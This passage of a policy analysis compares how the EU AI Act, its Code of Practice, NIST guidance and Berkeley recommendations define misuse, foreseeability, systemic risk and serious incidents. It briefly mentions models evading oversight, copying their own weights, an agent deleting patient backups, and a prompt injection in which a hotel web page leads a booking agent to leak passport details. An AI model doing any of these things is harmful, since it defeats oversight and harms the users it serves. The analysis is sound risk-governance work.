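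Often a company other than the original provider sets the purpose. A company that builds a hiring product on another company's model is a downstream provider under the Act, and its documents specify the product's intended purpose. A company that changes the intended purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk also takes over the provider's duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, then requires the original provider to cooperate, for example by telling the new provider about known limitations and ways the system can fail. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one.

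The Act regulates general-purpose models without relying on its definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse. That definition, in Article 3(13), covers only AI systems, and a model is a component that someone can build into a system. Models have their own chapter, under which providers of the most capable ones must assess and mitigate systemic risks. This duty depends on a model's capabilities and possible effects, so an assessor can start without knowing what the model is for.

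### The elements of systemic risk

A systemic risk under Article 3(65) must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. An unusual ability to find and exploit flaws in hospital software could qualify. Bad advice about painkillers probably would not, because much weaker models give it too. This requirement resembles marginal risk, except that it compares a model with less capable models rather than with what people can do without AI.

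The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market. This impact can come from the models' reach, for example when thousands of businesses depend on the same one, or from negative effects that have already occurred or are "reasonably foreseeable". The effects can be on society as a whole, fundamental rights, public security, safety or public health. An AI-assisted attack on hospitals affects public health and safety, one on a police communications network affects public security, and a model that helps an employer screen out applicants by religion affects fundamental rights. A flood of convincing false reports during an election might affect society as a whole even if it injured nobody.

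In Article 3(65), foreseeability applies to effects rather than uses. The definition doesn't require wrongdoing, so the effect could be caused by a criminal, an ordinary user or a model acting on its own.

Finally, the risk must be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", the series of companies between a model's developer and its users. For example, a flaw in a model used by 5,000 products can reach the customers of all of them. The definition does not specify how many products or people amount to "scale", or set a minimum number of deaths or sum of money. It has nevertheless become a starting point for academic work on classifying systemic risks.

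The requirement that a risk be specific to advanced capabilities keeps the regime narrow. Independent experts chaired the drafting of the systemic-risk rules in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and they call this requirement the core of the definition. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote the rules for only about 5 to 15 providers. The Act presumes that a model falls under the regime if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The chairs warned in 2025 that hundreds of models might pass this threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to limit the duties to risks specific to the frontier.

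A dangerous capability is specific to the most advanced models only until other models catch up. If a freely available model has the same capability a year later, the risk arguably no longer meets the Act's definition of systemic risk, even though more people can use the capability.

### The systemic risks in the Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties. In its Safety and Security chapter, it partly avoids the problem of a moving frontier by naming four "specified systemic risks" that every signatory must identify:

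- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** a model enables attacks or accidents, for instance because it makes it significantly easier for malicious actors to start work on such weapons or materials, or significantly increases the harm they could do.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure, again by lowering barriers or increasing the possible impact.
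- **Harmful manipulation:** a model enables someone to distort behaviour or beliefs strategically, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, with large populations or high-stakes decision-makers as the targets.

Malicious use is central to the weapons and cyber categories, though the weapons category also includes accidents. Manipulation could be carried out by a hostile state or by a company selling a product. Loss of control can occur without a malicious user, or any user at all, so a search for misuse would miss it.

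Signatories must also look for systemic risks outside the list. They start from five types of risk, which match the five areas that Article 3(65) lists for negative effects, from public health to society as a whole. The European Commission's Code gives examples they must draw on. These are:

- major accidents and risks to critical sectors or infrastructure;
- risks to public mental health, freedom of expression and information, non-discrimination, privacy and personal data;
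- risks to the environment, non-human welfare, economic security and democratic processes;
- concentration of power;
- illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising or false content, including child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

The signatory then examines the nature and sources of each candidate risk. The three essential characteristics come from Article 3(65): the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale along the value chain. Six further characteristics contribute to the judgement, but the example of the two million pupils who receive the same wrong dose shows that these six are of little use on their own.

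| Contributing characteristic | What it means | Wrong dose for two million pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Capability-dependent | The risk grows with the model's capabilities or may emerge at the frontier | Probably not; weaker models make the same mistake |
| Reach-dependent | The risk grows with the model's reach | Yes |
| High velocity | Harm can come quickly, perhaps before mitigations work | Yes, within one flu season |
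| Compounding or cascading | It can set off other systemic risks or chain reactions | Possibly, if hospitals fill up |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | Lasting changes are permanent or take extraordinary effort to repair | Yes, for the worst injuries |
| Asymmetric impact | A few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm | Yes, if one faulty update is the cause |

The case has four, perhaps five, of the six characteristics, but it does not meet the essential requirement that the risk be specific to advanced capabilities. A signatory could reasonably leave it off the list of systemic risks, although many people would call it a disaster for society.

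The list of risk sources is explicitly non-exhaustive. It includes 14 capabilities, such as evading human oversight; 10 propensities, such as discriminatory bias; and 13 affordances and features of the setting, such as access to tools. Two items in the last group concern misuse. One is the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors who might misuse the model. The other is "inappropriate use", such as applications that don't match the model's capabilities or propensities. This second item addresses the lack of an intended purpose by comparing a use with the model's abilities rather than its maker's intentions.

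The European Commission's Code also requires signatories to report how people have used the model, how they expect people to use it, and how they intend it to behave, including the topics on which it should refuse instructions. Their tests must include an open-ended search for unexpected behaviour, which makes a limited allowance for dangers nobody has foreseen.

For each identified risk, signatories to the Code normally define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. For risks other than the four specified ones, they may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. They must add a safety margin and may proceed only if they find the risks acceptable. They can express a risk estimate as a word such as "moderate" or as ranges for the probability of harm and its size in euros. The Code does not set a common level of acceptable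 risk, so one company may proceed at a level that another would reject.

### What falls between the two regimes

The separate regime resolves the objection for the most capable models but not for every general-purpose product. A homework chatbot that runs on an ordinary model and doesn't grade anyone may be neither a high-risk system nor a model with systemic risk. In that case, neither Article 9 nor the rules on systemic risk would require anyone to consider the girl's question in advance. Any remedy she has after the injury comes mainly from liability law.

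The 2026 amendment closes this gap for one kind of harm. It bans AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban on selling such systems covers those intended to produce this material. It also covers systems with other purposes if the material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Providers must design those safeguards to account for reasonably foreseeable misuse, and must correct misuse that they observe or that others report. These rules apply whether or not a system is high-risk.

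The recitals to the European Union's amendment suggest that misuse in the Act can be malicious. They include foreseeable attempts to get around safeguards, which are usually deliberate and often malicious. The definition in Article 3(13) applies throughout the Act, so it would be odd to exclude people who make such attempts when applying it under Article 9. Intent matters for deployers, the organisations that use a system professionally. The ban covers them only if they use the system for the purpose of making the forbidden material, and the recitals exclude accidental generation.

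The same provision fits the two-step view of proportionality. The words "reasonable and adequate" describe the safeguards, while the misuse only has to be reasonably foreseeable. Cost can therefore affect which safeguards a provider must build, but not whether a misuse is foreseeable.

### Serious incidents and the single death

Article 3(49) looks back at harm that has occurred, so foreseeability plays no part in it. An incident involving an AI system, or a malfunction of one, is serious if it leads "directly or indirectly" to any one of four results:

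- **Death or serious harm to a person's health.** One person is enough. The girl's liver damage would qualify, and "indirectly" covers the fact that she took the tablets herself.
- **Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.** An AI controller that destroys the transformers at a power station is a plausible case.
- **Infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights.** An employer's system might reject an applicant because of her ethnicity.
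- **Serious harm to property or the environment.** A faulty system at a chemical plant might release waste into a river.

Under the Act's definition of a serious incident, harm to health, property or the environment must be serious, but infringements of rights need not be. Read literally, one unlawful rejection could be a serious incident. The definition sets a higher bar for infrastructure, where disruption must be both serious and irreversible. A failure that stops a country's payments for a week is serious, but if the banks restore every account afterwards, a provider could argue that the disruption was not irreversible.

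The results also differ from the risks that a provider has to assess beforehand, which under Article 9 are risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The waste in the river could therefore lead to a report about environmental damage that the provider had no duty to assess, unless the waste also threatened people.

The Act has a separate term, "widespread infringement", for breaches of EU law protecting individuals that harm their collective interests in several countries. A breach can qualify if it harms, or is likely to harm, people in at least two member states other than the one where the conduct took place or the company is based. It can also qualify if the same operator breaks the law in the same way in at least three member states at once. Both tests measure scale by the number of countries involved rather than the number of people harmed.

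For models with systemic risk, the European Commission's Code sets reporting deadlines that depend on the type of harm. Each period starts when the signatory learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough. Signatories have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for the other harms. A disabled power grid must therefore be reported sooner than a death, which makes sense if authorities can still limit the damage. The cybersecurity category includes the copying of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by attackers or by the model itself. This category goes beyond Article 3(49), since someone could steal a model without causing any of the four results listed there.

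### Guidance on vague terms

Providers have complained that they can't tell what to report. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes many terms in the definition of a serious incident as undefined or vague, and reports broad criticism from industry. The complaint is fair for the term "indirectly". If a hiring system wrongly rejects a man who later becomes ill from stress, the definition doesn't make clear whether the system indirectly caused his illness. "Serious" is less of a problem, since doctors and courts regularly grade injuries.

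On 26 September 2025, the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* announced a public consultation on the draft, which covers high-risk systems. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the draft was meant to clarify vague terms, separate the duties of the companies involved, and explain how reports under the Act relate to those under other EU laws. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, reported that comments were due by 7 November and that the Commission planned for the final version to apply from 2 August 2026.

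Guidance can give examples of an indirect cause, but it cannot change the definition of a serious incident. If guidance limited the item on rights to serious infringements, a court could still point out that the legislators used "serious" in other items on the list but not in that one.

The Commission has also published a separate reporting template for general-purpose models with systemic risk. As act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes, the Commission says that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. This may reduce the worry that a careful record will help opposing lawyers, but it doesn't prevent them from reading the report.

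### Current wording and dates

The Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025, and the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. It left the definitions in Articles 3(13), 3(49) and 3(65) and the text of Article 9 unchanged. The main change was to the dates. The Commission had proposed linking the dates for the high-risk rules to standards, but the final text sets fixed dates.

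| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Definitions in Article 3 | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| Incident reports for high-risk systems, Article 73 | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Article 9, for uses the Act lists as high-risk | 2 December 2027 |
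| Article 9, for high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

As a result, the ban on intimate images and child sexual abuse material, rather than Article 9, became the first rule to give "reasonably foreseeable misuse" practical force. The EU's amendment moves most of the requirements for machinery into the separate machinery regulation, which the Commission must update so that the corresponding rules apply by 2 August 2028.

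The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for incident reporting, and the amendment did not postpone that article. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Article 73 therefore appears to be in force but to have no systems to apply to yet. The Commission is still working out which systems count as high-risk and, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, issued draft guidelines on classification around the time of the amendment.

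Many high-risk systems will stay outside the rules even then, because those already on the market on the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Some reports will go to the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising AI, instead of a national authority. These include reports about most high-risk systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model.

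## Impacts and deliberate misuse in NIST's guidance

The United States has no federal law that regulates AI as broadly as the AI Act does. Many American companies instead take their AI risk vocabulary from NIST, whose guidance is voluntary. The guidance itself imposes no fines and requires no incident reports, although a contract or another law may refer to it.

NIST has two ways of deciding which risks a company should look for. Its general 2023 framework starts from impacts, meaning whatever an AI system does to people, organisations or the wider world, regardless of what its users intended. Its draft guidelines for the most capable models start from a person who wants to do harm, and leave out accidents. The framework therefore covers the case of the girl who followed the homework chatbot's advice, but the guidelines do not.

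### Probability, magnitude and three classes of harm

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a "composite measure" of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. This is close to the definition in safety standards, but NIST adapts its account of consequences from ISO 31000 and includes good ones as well as bad. The homework company should therefore record that its chatbot helps pupils with fractions as well as that it may mislead them about medicine. For harmful events, NIST adds a narrower formula from a White House circular, which makes risk a function of the harm's size and likelihood.

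Neither formula requires assessors to multiply probability by the size of the consequences. The framework therefore allows an assessor who shares Kaplan and Garrick's worry about rare disasters to give a small chance of ruin more weight than its expected loss would suggest, and also allows another assessor to use the expected loss alone.

A diagram in the framework sorts harm into three classes, according to whether it falls on people, on an organisation or on an ecosystem. *Framing AI risks*, an online summary of the diagram, gives examples of each:

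- **People:** harm to a person's civil liberties, rights or safety; harm to a group, such as discrimination; and harm to society.
- **An organisation:** harm to its business operations or reputation, security breaches and loss of money.
- **An ecosystem:** harm to the natural environment, the global financial system or supply chains.

This list is much longer than the one in Guide 51. NIST's scheme clearly includes the AI failure that stops a country's payments for a week, because damage to the financial system is one of its examples. That case is doubtful under the product safety standards. The scheme also includes embarrassment to the company that made the system, which a product safety engineer would leave out but a board of directors would want to know about.

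The diagram is less helpful on scale because events that most people would call societal fall into two different classes. Harm to society is a kind of harm to people, while a banking collapse is harm to an ecosystem. NIST acknowledges in an appendix that AI risks can be "bigger than an enterprise" and can lead to societal impacts, but it sets no number of victims, sum of money or other threshold at which an impact becomes societal. The assessor therefore decides whether the two million pupils with the wrong dose count as very many individual harms or as one harm to society.

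### What Map 1.1 and Map 5.1 ask for

The second half of the framework gives short statements of what an organisation should achieve, grouped under four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Most users start with policies under Govern and then turn to Map, where they work out what a particular system might do and to whom. Users may choose among the statements, which NIST does not intend as a checklist.

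Under Map 1.1, which covers context, the organisation should understand and document a system's intended purposes, its potentially beneficial uses, the laws and norms that apply, and the settings in which people will use it. This includes the types of users and their expectations, and the good and bad impacts that uses of the system could have on individuals, communities, organisations, society and the planet.

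For the homework company, that means recording that its users are children, that many work alone in the evening, and that they expect correct answers. NIST warns elsewhere in the framework that people may assume an AI system works well in all settings. The girl made that assumption when she went from asking about history to asking about painkillers, because the second answer looked no less reliable than the first.

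Under Map 5.1, the organisation estimates the likelihood and magnitude of each impact it has identified, whether beneficial or harmful. It can base the estimates on expected use, past uses of AI in similar contexts, public incident reports, feedback from people outside the development team, or other data.

The term "expected use" does some of the work that "reasonably foreseeable misuse" does in other frameworks. Suppose the logs of an older homework chatbot show that one question in 200 was about health, and the new product will receive three million questions a month. Testers find that 2% of its answers on health are dangerous. The estimate is then

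3,000,000 × 1/200 × 0.02 = 300 dangerous answers a month

Most pupils will ignore the advice or check it with a parent, so the company needs another estimate of how many will act on it. The magnitude ranges from a stomach ache to liver failure. The company never has to decide whether a health question is misuse, because it expects such questions regardless of its terms of use, and that is enough to put the impact on the list.

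The same approach covers harm from ordinary use. If teachers report that pupils who use the chatbot for every essay are learning less, that is feedback from outside the team about a harmful impact. Map 5.1 treats it the same way as the overdose and the improvement in fractions. The framework has no formula for weighing harms against benefits.

Most of the evidence listed in Map 5.1 concerns the past, which is a weakness when a system has a new ability, because no public database will contain incidents caused by it. NIST makes some allowance for this. It cautions that a risk nobody can measure properly is not necessarily low (or high). Measure 3.1 calls for a way to track unanticipated risks, and Manage 2.3 calls for procedures to deal with previously unknown ones. These provisions resemble Kaplan and Garrick's category of "other" accidents, except that NIST does not ask anyone to estimate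 the probability of unknown risks.

### Three terms without definitions

The framework uses the word "misuse" once, in a passage on security about "unexpected or adversarial use (or abuse or misuse)" of a model or its data. NIST doesn't explain how abuse differs from misuse. The passage also leaves unclear whether misuse requires bad intent, because an adversary means to do something the owner would object to, but an unexpected use could be innocent.

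The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" does not appear. The closest wording is in a list of the Map function's benefits for organisations, which should become better at identifying "known and foreseeable negative impacts" of intended use and at anticipating the risks of use beyond it. "Foreseeable" here describes an impact, as in the EU's definition of systemic risk, and not a kind of behaviour.

The word "foreseeable" limits only the part about intended use. On a strict reading, a company should look for foreseeable harm when people use a system as intended, and for any harm when they don't. NIST probably did not mean to ask for more foresight about strange uses than about normal ones. The wording matters little while the framework is voluntary, but a customer who copies it into a contract might have to argue about what it means.

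The word "catastrophic" also occurs only once, in NIST's advice that development and deployment should stop safely when a system presents unacceptable risks, and resume only when the organisation can manage them sufficiently. NIST gives three examples of unacceptable risk: serious damage is about to happen, severe harm is already occurring, or "catastrophic risks are present".

That advice depends on how bad an outcome has to be to count as catastrophic and when a risk counts as present, and NIST leaves both decisions to the organisation. Suppose a developer thinks there is one chance in 100,000 that its model will help someone disable a national power grid. The possible damage is enormous, and some would say the risk is present because the probability is above zero. The developer could equally decide that so small a chance is acceptable, since NIST does not prescribe how much risk anyone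 should tolerate.

NIST's example of severe harms that are already occurring could have wider effects than its example of catastrophe, because it includes no number of victims. If the homework company learns that its chatbot has put one girl in hospital and is still telling other pupils to take the same dose, NIST's advice, read literally, is to take the product offline until the company can manage the problem. Before the injury, the advice would have been milder, because NIST says only that a potential for serious injury or death calls for the most urgent priority and the most thorough risk management.

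NIST's framework can reasonably leave out numerical thresholds because it is meant for organisations of every size and sector, under any legal regime, and a threshold that suits a hospital may not suit a video compression company. NIST tells organisations to follow their industry's existing definitions of harm, and to define a reasonable risk tolerance where none exist. The range of organisations is a weaker reason for leaving out definitions, since NIST could have said whether misuse includes honest mistakes without setting an acceptable number of them.

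### The Generative AI Profile and the revision of the framework

The framework predates most of the public's experience with chatbots, and in July 2024 NIST supplemented it with the Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1). The profile is meant to help organisations identify risks that are unique to, or made worse by, AI systems that produce text, images and other content. Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*, a legal teaching text, reproduces much of the profile. The suggested actions mainly concern governance, content provenance, testing before deployment and incident disclosure. The profile uses the framework's definition of risk, and NIST planned to publish a glossary of the profile's own terms online later.

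The framework is under revision for political reasons. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a note above NIST's online edition. Version 1.0 does not contain the words "misinformation" or "climate change", so the order, taken literally, affects only the references to diversity, equity and inclusion. One outcome under Govern gives priority to diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce, and an appendix lists experts in that field among those who might help design a system.

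An edit confined to those passages would not change the definition of risk, Map 5.1 or the advice to stop. NIST could also read the order more broadly and revisit the passages that list the environment and the planet among the things AI can harm. On its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, NIST says only that it is revising the framework. Version 1.0 remains the available text, and in April 2026 NIST was still building on it with a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile.

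### Deliberate misuse in AI 800-1

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), usually called AI 800-1, covers the most capable models. It is the second public draft of voluntary guidelines by the US AI Safety Institute, which was then part of NIST. Its glossary defines misuse risk as "a risk that an AI model will be deliberately misused to cause harm". The entry refers to the AI RMF for the word "risk" but leaves out the good consequences that the AI RMF includes.

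The guidelines apply to "dual-use" foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that could serve dangerous purposes as well as useful ones. Under the definition, which NIST takes from a 2023 executive order, such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. A model also qualifies if someone could easily modify it to perform well at these tasks. Safeguards meant to prevent dangerous use do not exempt a model from the definition.

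A developer begins by writing what NIST calls threat profiles. Each one describes a person or group who might misuse the model, the sequence of tasks they would have to complete, how much the model helps with each task, and the harm that would result. For instance, a gang extorting hospitals would have to find a flaw in their software, write a program that exploits it, get into the network, lock the files and collect the ransom without being caught. A model might be good at the first two steps but useless for the last. NIST notes that the same ability can belong in several profiles, since a foreign government would use it differently from a gang.

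For every profile, the developer estimates how likely and how bad the harm would be, based on the attackers' motives and resources and the model's abilities. NIST suggests using numbers as well as words where possible, and refers developers to SP 800-30, its general guide to risk assessment, which contains a scale for rating impact.

The process in AI 800-1 does not cover the girl's case, because she meant no harm and a footnote excludes accidental harm to public safety. The exclusion would still apply if two million pupils had followed the same advice. AI 800-1 covers crime but not predictable mistakes, whereas Guide 51 requires suppliers to plan for such mistakes and the European paper on use conditions lets them ignore most crime.

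NIST does not use the word "misuse" quite consistently. Another footnote describes "unauthorized use", in which someone misuses access they obtained legitimately, for example by jailbreaking a model (tricking it into ignoring its restrictions) or by breaking its terms of service. A pupil who asks a chatbot a forbidden medical question has arguably broken its terms, and so misused it in the footnote's sense, but she presents no misuse risk as the glossary defines it.

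A test based on intent is also hard to apply to recklessness. For example, a student might ask a model to write a program that copies itself from computer to computer, because he wants to see whether it works. If the program escaped from the school's network and closed a hospital, the harm would be serious and his use of the model deliberate, but he would not have used it *to cause* harm. The definition seems to exclude him, although a developer who planned for malicious hackers would have prepared for much the same request.

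### Public safety and sexual abuse imagery

AI 800-1 addresses harm to public safety or national security, and NIST uses "public safety" as shorthand for security, economic security, and public health or safety. Several of its examples could be catastrophic, such as people using a model to help develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or to carry out cyberattacks.

But the same list includes child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people made without their consent. Making one such image of a classmate is misuse in NIST's sense and may do her lasting damage, but it isn't a catastrophe for society. NIST does not explain how a single image threatens public safety. The best explanation is probably that people could use a widely available model to harm many victims, in which case NIST is counting many separate harms together. "Misuse risk" in this document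 therefore covers more than catastrophic risk.

The requirement of intent is also hard to apply to the images, because a boy who makes one may insist that it was a joke. NIST treats producing this material as a harm from misuse and does not suggest that a developer should ask why the user wanted it. For weapons, the developer has to think much harder about motive, because a question about nerve agent chemistry may come from a student, a doctor or a poisoner.

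NIST's guidance also omits disasters that a model could cause by itself, with no malicious user involved. One of the three abilities that can make a model "dual-use" is evading human control through deception. NIST thus counts loss of control as a reason to regard a model as dangerous, but gives guidance only on people who exploit the model. The EU's Code of Practice lists loss of control as a separate risk.

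### Marginal risk

AI 800-1 applies only to marginal risk, which NIST describes as the "additional or novel misuse risk" that a model introduces. A developer has to compare what attackers can do with the model to what they could already do with search engines, textbooks, ordinary software or other AI models.

Suppose criminals attack hospital computers 200 times a year, and one attack in 100 forces a hospital to turn patients away. A new model makes such attacks easier, so that there are 300 a year and two in 100 succeed:

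- without the model: 200 × 0.01 = 2 hospitals a year
- with the model: 300 × 0.02 = 6 hospitals a year

The marginal risk is four hospitals a year, because two of the six harmed would have been harmed without the model. The increase comes from more people attempting attacks and from each attempt succeeding more often. NIST asks developers to consider the number of attackers and their effectiveness, as well as the cost and scale of attacks.

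This approach is most justified when the model supplies only a small part of what an attacker needs. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon also needs materials, equipment and a way to spread it. NIST points out that controls on physical materials may affect the danger far more than anything a developer does, and that criminals may already have better tools. A developer that withheld a model because it could recite a public textbook would lose the model's benefits without preventing any harm.

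The result depends heavily on the baseline, though, which NIST defines to include existing AI models. If a rival released an equally capable model last month, attacks may already have reached six hospitals a year. The marginal risk of the second model is then close to zero, even though it is just as useful to the gang as the first. Both companies could assess their models honestly, and only the one that released its model first would find a problem.

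A series of small steps causes similar trouble. Say that each of ten successive models raises the number of hospitals affected by 10% over the level its predecessor left behind. No single release looks alarming, but together they take the figure from 2 to

2 × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 5.2 hospitals a year

A developer could avoid this by comparing each model with what was available on a fixed date as well as with the current market, but NIST does not specify a date. NIST does recommend looking at less powerful models and prioritizing any misuse risk they already present. The comparison might have the opposite effect and make such a risk look smaller, because the weaker model is part of the baseline.

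Marginal risk also differs from the EU's test for systemic risk, which depends on whether a danger is specific to the most advanced models. NIST asks whether a particular model increases the existing risk. A model somewhat behind the frontier could do so if it were the first that anyone could download and run without supervision, and under AI 800-1 its developer would have to consider that.

### How the drafts changed and what critics wanted

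Marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what attackers could already do, became prominent only in the second draft of NIST's guidelines. The first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), already advised developers to compare a model with the other resources available to an attacker, citing a paper on the societal impact of open foundation models and a RAND study of AI in large-scale biological attacks. But its section on scope did not use the term "marginal risk" or limit the guidelines to added risk.

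| | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of misuse risk | Risk of deliberate misuse to cause harm | The same, plus the AI RMF's reference to probability and magnitude |
| Harm to | Public safety | Public safety or national security |
| Examples of misuse | Weapons, cyberattacks, deception and obfuscation, sexual abuse imagery | The same without deception and obfuscation |
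| Marginal risk | A recommended comparison | A limit on the scope of the guidelines |
| Accidents | Excluded in a note | Excluded in a note |
| Bias, discrimination and hallucination | Named as outside the scope | No longer named |
| Unacceptable risk | Developer sets a threshold for each threat profile | Developer considers its own risk tolerance |

Neither draft sets a numerical risk threshold for all companies that could serve as a definition of catastrophe (last row). Under the first draft, a company would have had to decide in advance how much misuse risk was too much, and NIST suggested documenting the answer. In the second, NIST asks companies to match safeguards to the model's capabilities and explain why they are adequate. It also suggests a margin of safety between the risk a company estimates before release and the risk the model may pose in use, with a larger margin for severe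 or uncertain risks.

The glossary also lost its entry for "capability of concern", which the first draft defined as one that could enable malicious behaviour causing *serious* harm to public safety. Of all the glossary entries, it came closest to setting a minimum level of severity. The definition of misuse risk, which was kept, refers simply to harm.

NIST reports in *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* that it received comments from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society. It says it responded in part by emphasizing marginal risk more clearly. It also added advice for developers of open models, guidance for other companies in the supply chain, and appendices on testing, cyberattacks, and chemical and biological misuse. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, submitted detailed comments and later wrote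 that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

In *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of highly capable AI, welcomed the first draft and accepted its focus on malicious actors. But MIRI said that guidance was still needed on accidents and on misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The second draft still excluded accidents and added no guidance on misalignment.

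MIRI's point is fair when applied to the guidance as a whole, though it does not justify rewriting a document about misuse. A developer can guard against criminal use of a model by checking who its customers are and blocking suspicious requests, but neither measure would do much about a model that misleads its own developers. The AI RMF already covers accidents, as NIST could reply, but in general terms that leave developers to work out what safeguards a dangerous model needs.

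NIST seems never to have finalized AI 800-1. Its announcement still presents the second draft as open for comments until 15 March 2025. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), updated in March 2026, mentions only the two drafts and describes the project as active in August 2025. On 20 January 2025, five days after the second draft came out, President Trump revoked the executive order that had supplied the definition of a dual-use model.

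### Incidents and attacks in the 2026 documents

NIST's more recent work covers accidents again. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a workshop on 14 May 2026, proposed two categories of incident. The first is an attack on an AI system, such as stealing a model or corrupting its training data. The second is harm caused by the development, use or malfunction of an AI system. Raunak and Cihon call AI the object of the first kind of incident and the subject of the second.

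The second category includes both of NIST's earlier ideas. Under "malicious use or misuse", Raunak and Cihon list a criminal who gets help with a bioweapon and a state that runs cyberattacks through several accounts. Under malfunction, they list hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), failures in critical infrastructure, and flattery that encourages a user's delusions or self-harm. The girl's overdose counts as a malfunction regardless of her intentions, because the classification depends on what the chatbot did wrong.

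This solves her case neatly but would not suit every accident. The driver who trusted her lane-keeping system too much also relied on a machine that made a mistake, and ISO 21448 treats her inattention as misuse. The workshop's scheme would probably class the same crash as a malfunction, with no obvious place to record the driver's part in it. Raunak and Cihon also suggest that the definition of harm could be limited to national security and public safety. If NIST adopted that limit, a single overdose might again fall outside the definition.

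NIST published its report on the workshop, Internal Report 8621, in November 2026. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the NIST bulletin announcing the report, records more than 400 participants. The bulletin separates attacks on AI systems from harm due to "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". The newest documents use "super intelligence" or "SI" where earlier ones used "AI" because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use the new term, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November. The order did not change the legal definition.

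The third item was not a separate heading in the May slides. It is useful for AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves and can do damage without deliberate misuse or an obvious fault. Suppose a hospital tells an agent to free up storage space, and it deletes the only backup of the patient records. Nobody misused the agent, and it did free up the space. The bulletin does not define the three terms, so an investigator could still call this a malfunction, but the extra category lets the hospital classify it as something other than misuse or malfunction.

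*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), NIST's draft SP 2400-102, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge and by the stage of a system's life at which they occur. Its keywords include "abuse", alongside data poisoning, evasion and breaches of privacy. All of these are things an adversary does, so "abuse" here means deliberate misuse, not a user's honest mistake. The draft is open for comment until 18 December 2026, and NIST (2026) describes the draft's focus as attacks on agents.

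Agents make it harder to say who the misuser is. A thief might hide instructions in a hotel's web page, so that a travel company's agent reads them while booking a room and sends him the customer's passport details. The customer and the company both used the agent as its maker intended. The thief never opened an account or accepted any terms of use, and he is hardly a user in Guide 51's sense. The theft could fit two of the workshop's categories, because the planted instructions are an attack on the agent and the customer's loss is harm that the agent caused.

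## Misuse, foreseeable impact and catastrophic effect in the Berkeley guidance

NIST's 2023 framework does not define "misuse", "foreseeable" or "catastrophic". Barrett and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, had already tried to fill this gap with recommendations they wrote in 2022, while NIST was still drafting, and revised in February 2023, a month after the framework came out. They thought NIST had mostly presented catastrophic risk as a challenge and given little detail on how to address it. They assumed NIST lacked the resources to write that detail, so they wrote some that it could copy. NIST did not adopt their definitions, but a company can still use them to supplement the framework when it identifies impacts under Map 1.1 and rates them under Map 5.1.

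The Berkeley guidance sets out one procedure in which a company lists the ways people might misuse its system, works out which impacts it should foresee, and rates how bad each one would be, up to and including catastrophe.

### One term for accidents and attacks

Barrett and colleagues treat "misuse case" and "abuse case" as synonyms. Both mean a way in which an adversary or an intended user could misuse a system, either "intentionally and maliciously, or unintentionally and accidentally". An intended user generally uses the system in the ways and settings the organisation had in mind. The girl who asks the homework chatbot about painkillers is an intended user who misuses it by accident. An adversary is typically an outside attacker, but can also be an unintended or even an intended user who takes harmful actions with the system, such as a poisoner who asks the same chatbot for a lethal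 dose.

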